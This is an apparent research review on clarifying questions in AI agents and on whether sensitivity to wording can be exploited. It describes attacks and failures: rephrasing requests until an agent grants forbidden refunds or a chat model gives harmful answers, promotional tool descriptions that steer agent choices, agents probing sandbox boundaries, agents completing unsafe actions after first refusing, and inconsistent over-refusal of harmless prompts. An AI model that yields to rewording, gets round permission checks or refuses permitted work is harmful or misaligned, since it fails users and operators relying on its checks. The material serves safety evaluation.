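*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real software issues. GPT-4o shortened each issue, removing much of the detail. The agents worked on the full issue, on the short version, or on the short version with access to a simulated user who knew the full text. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, all the models solved significantly more of the shortened issues than they did without the user. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated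 user also knew which files needed changing, but real users often don't.

A separate experiment let the agents decide whether to ask questions. The table shows how often they failed to ask about a shortened issue and how often they asked about a full one. The "neutral" prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and the "strong" prompt said that questions were critical to success.

| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
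|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling shortened issues from full ones. It mostly made Llama ask about everything, and Qwen never asked. These failures are striking because the two kinds of issue looked so different. *Ambig-DS* (2026) found a similar pattern in data-science agents. A prompt that encouraged questions produced many needless ones, while a cautious prompt often led agents to choose a default silently.

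Models sometimes notice a gap in a request but proceed without resolving it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet almost always answer it without seeking clarification. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents that query databases listed useful questions in advance, asked some of them and then often wrote the query with the rest unresolved.

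In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report one number for their confidence in the next action and another for their doubt about the request at each step. If the doubt reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which were missing a detail such as a colour or a destination.

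The main measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that prompted one. The two-number method beat reporting a single confidence score, but its average F1 was only 0.46 on shopping and 0.68 on household tasks. An agent that asked about every request would score

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

Measured by F1, the method did worse than constant questioning on shopping tasks and about as well on household tasks. However, F1 doesn't capture that users would find constant questioning more annoying.

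Newer models still rarely ask users for clarification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-use agents with simulated users, who most often left requirements unsaid in information tasks. In those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Across all models, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had omitted, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

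Users' answers to an agent's questions can also cause failures. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so every run failed. When the agent didn't ask, it succeeded on the original request. Most of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, so real users might have caused fewer failures. *AM-Bench* (2026), which pairs complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks, likewise notes that asking more questions does not necessarily lead to larger gains.

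### Using disagreement to decide when to ask

In most of these agent experiments, the model decided when to ask. Programming research has made more use of disagreement between generated programs as the signal to ask. Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's method with GPT-4.1-mini, using a second language model as the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking when the programs disagreed raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% on the original tasks. In 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, all the programs had the same error from the start, so the user got a wrong program without being asked a question.

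They also report that consistent errors rose from 23.0% to 48.7% of these tasks after questioning. The simulation continued until all the programs agreed, so every task outside the 51.3% solved correctly had to end as a consistent error. The increase therefore doesn't show that the questions did harm.

Comparing different models could expose more of these shared assumptions. Mitsui cites results from Orchid, the benchmark that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. Given ambiguous descriptions, two programs written by the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, while two written by different models did so on 57%. But some of the extra disagreement may come from differences in ability, which would cause false alarms.

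The closest methods for robots measure uncertainty without comparing complete plans made from reworded requests. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model lists and scores possible next steps, and the robot asks a person for help if more than one remains plausible. *CLARA* (2023) estimates how uncertain a command is, then separates ambiguous commands from those the robot can't carry out. The experiments with coding, shopping and computer-use agents don't compare complete plans across rewordings either.

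Matsnev rejects repeated sampling for agents because running a model several times at every step would be too slow and expensive. That objection is weaker if the agent compares plans only once, before its first irreversible action. It could draft a few plans from different wordings and clarifications of the request, ignore differences in how they reach the same result, and ask the user about differences that would change the result.

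Whether to ask also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes SAGE-Agent, which tracks uncertainty about tool parameters and asks the question whose answer has the highest expected value. Suppose 80% of users who say "clean up my inbox" want archiving and 20% want deletion. If archiving by mistake does 1 unit of harm, always archiving has an expected harm of 0.2, so the agent shouldn't ask a question that would itself do 0.5. Now suppose the same split is over which of two accounts to use for an invoice, and a wrong payment does 20 units of harm. The expected harm of not asking is then 4, so the agent should ask. A rule based on disagreement alone would treat the two cases alike, because the entropy is 0.72 bits in both.

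## Whether dependence on wording can be exploited

Clarifying questions help when a request is vague, but not when a user clearly asks for something they shouldn't get. Suppose an airline's service agent may refund only refundable tickets. If rewording a request sometimes changes what the agent does, honest customers may occasionally receive refunds they aren't owed because of how they phrased the request. A dishonest customer could also keep rephrasing until the agent issues a refund. The agent's average failure rate across paraphrases measures the first problem but can be a very poor guide to the second.

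### One success is enough

Suppose every wording has a 2% chance of producing a wrongful refund, independently of the others. A customer who tries 50 wordings gets at least one refund with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

The results of different wordings are not independent, because the wordings all go to the same agent and concern the same ticket. The agent might misread the fare rules for 2% of tickets and handle the rest correctly, whatever the customer writes. The average failure rate is still 2%, but trying 50 wordings then helps the customer no more than trying one. At the other extreme, exactly one of the 50 wordings might work for each ticket, so a customer who tries them all always succeeds. An average failure rate of 2% is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 2% to 100% for a customer who tries all 50. Customers can also learn from the agent's replies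 and share wordings that worked. A worst-case score is a closer measure of security, but it covers only the wordings that somebody tested.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much failures overlap across versions of a request in chat models without tools. Five models received 370 harmful requests, each in its original form and four other versions, including a paraphrase and a translation. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer. The last column combines the rates for the five versions as if failures were independent.

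| Model | Original | Worst single version | Any of the five | Any, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 58% |

Trying all five versions of a request produced a harmful answer more often than the worst single version did, but only between two-fifths and two-thirds as often as it would have if the versions had succeeded independently. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no alternative version had a higher failure rate than the original, so a tester who looked only at averages would conclude that rewording made the model slightly safer. Yet the share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once rose from 14.9% with the original alone to 27.8% with all five versions.

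Repeating the original requests five times at temperature zero changed no verdicts in the two models the researchers checked, so the wording must explain the increase in those two. Excluding reworded versions that had lost the original intent made little difference, although the same model judged both intent and harm. Rewording also made the models refuse 6–18% of the harmless requests they had answered in the original wording.

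When a model's output is random, an attacker can repeat the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries when it always chose the most probable next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled randomly 10,000 times per query.

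To measure such small probabilities more cheaply, they sampled $k$ replies from an altered copy of the model, $q$, which gives harmful answers more often. They then weighted each reply $x_i$ to a query $c$ by how much more or less likely it was under the original model, $p$:

$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. They applied this to 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 queries, none written as an attack. Rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's probability went from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording. If the other wordings were all close to zero, the average over all 26 would be about 0.7%, but someone who knew the worst one would have a 65% chance of success within five tries.

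The highest of 25 estimates is probably somewhat too high. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates needed fewer attempts to produce harmful answers. Angell and colleagues also report that their estimates forecast the worst-case risk on unseen queries. That test was easier than it sounds, because they split the rewordings at random, which would leave paraphrases of nearly every "unseen" query in the data used to make the forecast.

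### Agents with vague instructions

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models tools, folders of simulated public-service records, and little direction beyond instructions such as "Do what you want." They counted turns in which an agent probed the boundaries of its environment. Most of these turns involved reasoning about blocked software imports, and few were attempts to escape.

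One pilot tested rewording in 80 runs with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in a nearly empty environment. Most behaviour was similar under every wording, including whether the agents produced files and how much they explored. But one model's rate of boundary probing fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1. In a second pilot, set in a city's budget process, two rewordings raised Llama's rate from 0.13 to 0.6–1.0. With about ten runs per model and wording, one or two unusual runs could change these averages substantially.

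A rerun of one original wording gives another reason for caution. In the budget scenario, Llama produced a file or set itself a task in 53% of runs under "Do what you want" and in 80–100% under two rewordings. But when Kozachek and Srivastava repeated the original wording, the figure was 100%, so the rate differed no more between wordings than between two batches of identical runs. The repeat results don't include how often the agents probed, so there is no such baseline for the change in probing. Nobody in these experiments was choosing words to cause harm, so the results apply only to ordinary rewording.

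### Tool descriptions as advertisements

A company that offers a tool can choose words that agents read on behalf of many users, and it has a reason to look for wording that makes agents call its tool more often. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. With MCP, a model chooses a tool based on the names of the tools and their servers, their descriptions and their parameters, according to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026).

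Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how far a description alone can shift this choice. They took 258 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, each with one suitable tool, and added a second tool that did the same thing but had an edited description. They presented each pair in both orders. The table shows the ratio of the models' correct uses of the edited tool to their correct uses of the original.

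| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| More professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| More casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| One promotional sentence added | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Several edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

The changes of tone are the closest to paraphrases, and they hardly mattered. This fits the tiny effect of harmless description changes in *AgentRobustBench*. Promotional claims had a large effect even though the tools were identical. A model could therefore pass a paraphrase test on its tool descriptions and still be strongly affected by promotional claims. Reasoning did not prevent this, since o4-mini, a reasoning model, was the most sensitive to the promotional sentence in a wider comparison of ten models.

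The order of the list also mattered. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of tasks and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen never used the second correctly. A marketplace that always lists tools in the same order would give some sellers a large advantage however they described their tools.

The users in this experiment would have lost nothing, because both tools worked equally well. But a promoted tool may be worse, cost more or mishandle data. Like rewording, promotion should matter less when one tool is clearly better. A ratio of 7.5 to 1 corresponds to a lead of $\ln 7.5 \approx 2$ in the earlier formula for choosing between two tools. If promoting the rival always reduced the better tool's lead by 2, a 98% share would fall to 88%, but a 62% share would fall to 18%.

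If every seller promotes its tool, nobody gains much and the descriptions become less useful. When the two strongest edits competed across the ten models, they won 38% and 37% of tasks. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) draws an analogy with markets where buyers can't judge quality, and warns that unverifiable descriptions can make a tool registry uninformative. *Toolflation* (2026) simulates a market to study this competition. Its sellers can compete only through descriptions of up to 300 characters, so the simulation leaves out the prices and reputations that might restrain them in practice.

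Faghih and colleagues expect that making models less sensitive to wording would help only partly, because nothing ties a tool's description to what the tool does. They suggest giving agents records of each tool's past behavior, collected by a trusted third party or agreed on by many agents.

### Refusals and permission checks

Most evidence on whether harmless rewording changes refusals comes from chat models, and the results vary widely. *ManagerBench* (2025) tests how models weigh an operational goal against harm. Paraphrasing the goal changed four models' harm scores by at most 5 points, and by less than 0.2 for three of them. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reworded short introductions in which the user claimed a legal role. Llama's refusals changed by one in 200 requests, but Apertus's rose from 34 to 57 for one role and from 29 to 55 for another.

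*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports a larger difference. Models never refused when asked for a list of doctors or nursing homes, but refused 64–84% of the time when asked about advice or trust. Those questions are not strictly equivalent, since recommending someone to trust takes more responsibility than naming options.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) argue in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* that how often a model refuses is separate from how consistently it refuses. They assembled about 10,000 prompts meant to be harmless, in clusters of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of them. The researchers compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. By their measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were seriously "confused", but only 0.4% of Qwen's. However,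 the measure rises as the refused prompt differs more from its accepted neighbours in certain respects, and those differences could be a good reason to treat the prompts differently. The number of clusters that contain both refusals and answers would be easier to interpret.

Even stable refusals in chat would not guarantee safe actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to a forbidden tool call in the ordinary tool setting, such as one that left a required approval blank. The versions with tools also named particular tools, so wording may account for some of the gap. The benchmark includes a reworded variant of each request, but the main results pool the variants, so they don't show whether an agent that refused one wording would refuse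 the other.

Permission is harder to test than refusal because the same refund may be allowed in one case and forbidden in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) keeps the operation the same and changes the authorization. To pass, a system must block the forbidden action and still carry out the authorized one. A paraphrase test would instead keep the authorization the same and change only the wording. None of these studies reports such a test for an agent's permission checks.

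Rewordings in such a test must not change what the user has permitted. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does not count even an enthusiastic question as authorization. A developer who asks how to release a new software version has not told the agent to release it. An agent that explains the procedure when asked how, but releases the version when told to, is treating the two messages correctly.

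In *Mind the GAP* (2026), changing the developer's standing instructions shifted tool-call safety by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. But one of the three versions added safety rules, so the versions were not paraphrases of one another. Controls that operated while the agents ran reduced information leaks in all six models, though they did not detectably reduce attempts at forbidden calls. A program that checks the fare type before any refund is issued would not depend on the customer's phrasing.

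*BLINDSPOT* (2026) comes closer to the case of the dishonest customer because it continues to pressure an agent after a refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 later completed an unsafe action in 8% of the cases it had first refused, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 47% and Mistral Large 3 in 60%. Continued pressure involves more than paraphrasing, but these results show that an agent's first refusal does not guarantee it will keep refusing.

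### Would a low invariance score predict manipulation?

None of these studies tests whether agents with low paraphrase-invariance scores are easier to manipulate. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the closest method, JailGuard, which alters an incoming prompt in several ways and uses differences between the responses to detect an attack. This can identify a suspicious prompt but doesn't establish which agents are vulnerable.

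Dependence on wording probably doesn't have a simple relationship to how easily an agent can be exploited. An agent that grants every refund and one that refuses every refund are both perfectly invariant, but only the first is easy to exploit. General carelessness could also make an agent both sensitive to wording and easy to exploit, which would produce a misleading correlation. In the five-model chat study, the Gemini and DeepSeek models gave more harmful answers to the original requests than the GPT models did. They also refused some versions of a request but not others more often, for 24–39% of requests compared with 15–18% for the GPT models.

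A direct test could work as follows:

1. Give at least 20 agents several vetted paraphrases of permitted and forbidden requests, rerun each wording, and calculate the excess disagreement in their actions.
2. Have a separate team, which has not seen the scores, try to bring about specified wrong actions on new tasks, with the same number of attempts against each agent.
3. Count forbidden actions and inspect the final database, as *TACT-Bench* (2026) does for attempts to manipulate agents through conversation. Check that lawful requests still succeed, so that an agent that does nothing doesn't look secure.
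4. See whether the invariance score improves predictions of successful manipulation once the agent's general ability and its failure rate on the original wordings are known.

The third step should also record why an attempt failed. In a sample of 100 safe outcomes from *TACT-Bench*, a judge found an explicit refusal in only 58. In the other 42, the agent might have been confused or failed to carry out the action, and a more capable agent might succeed.

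With 20 agents, a correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and models from the same company are not independent data points. Comparing tasks within each agent would therefore also help, by showing whether attackers succeed more often on tasks where harmless rewording had changed what the agent did.
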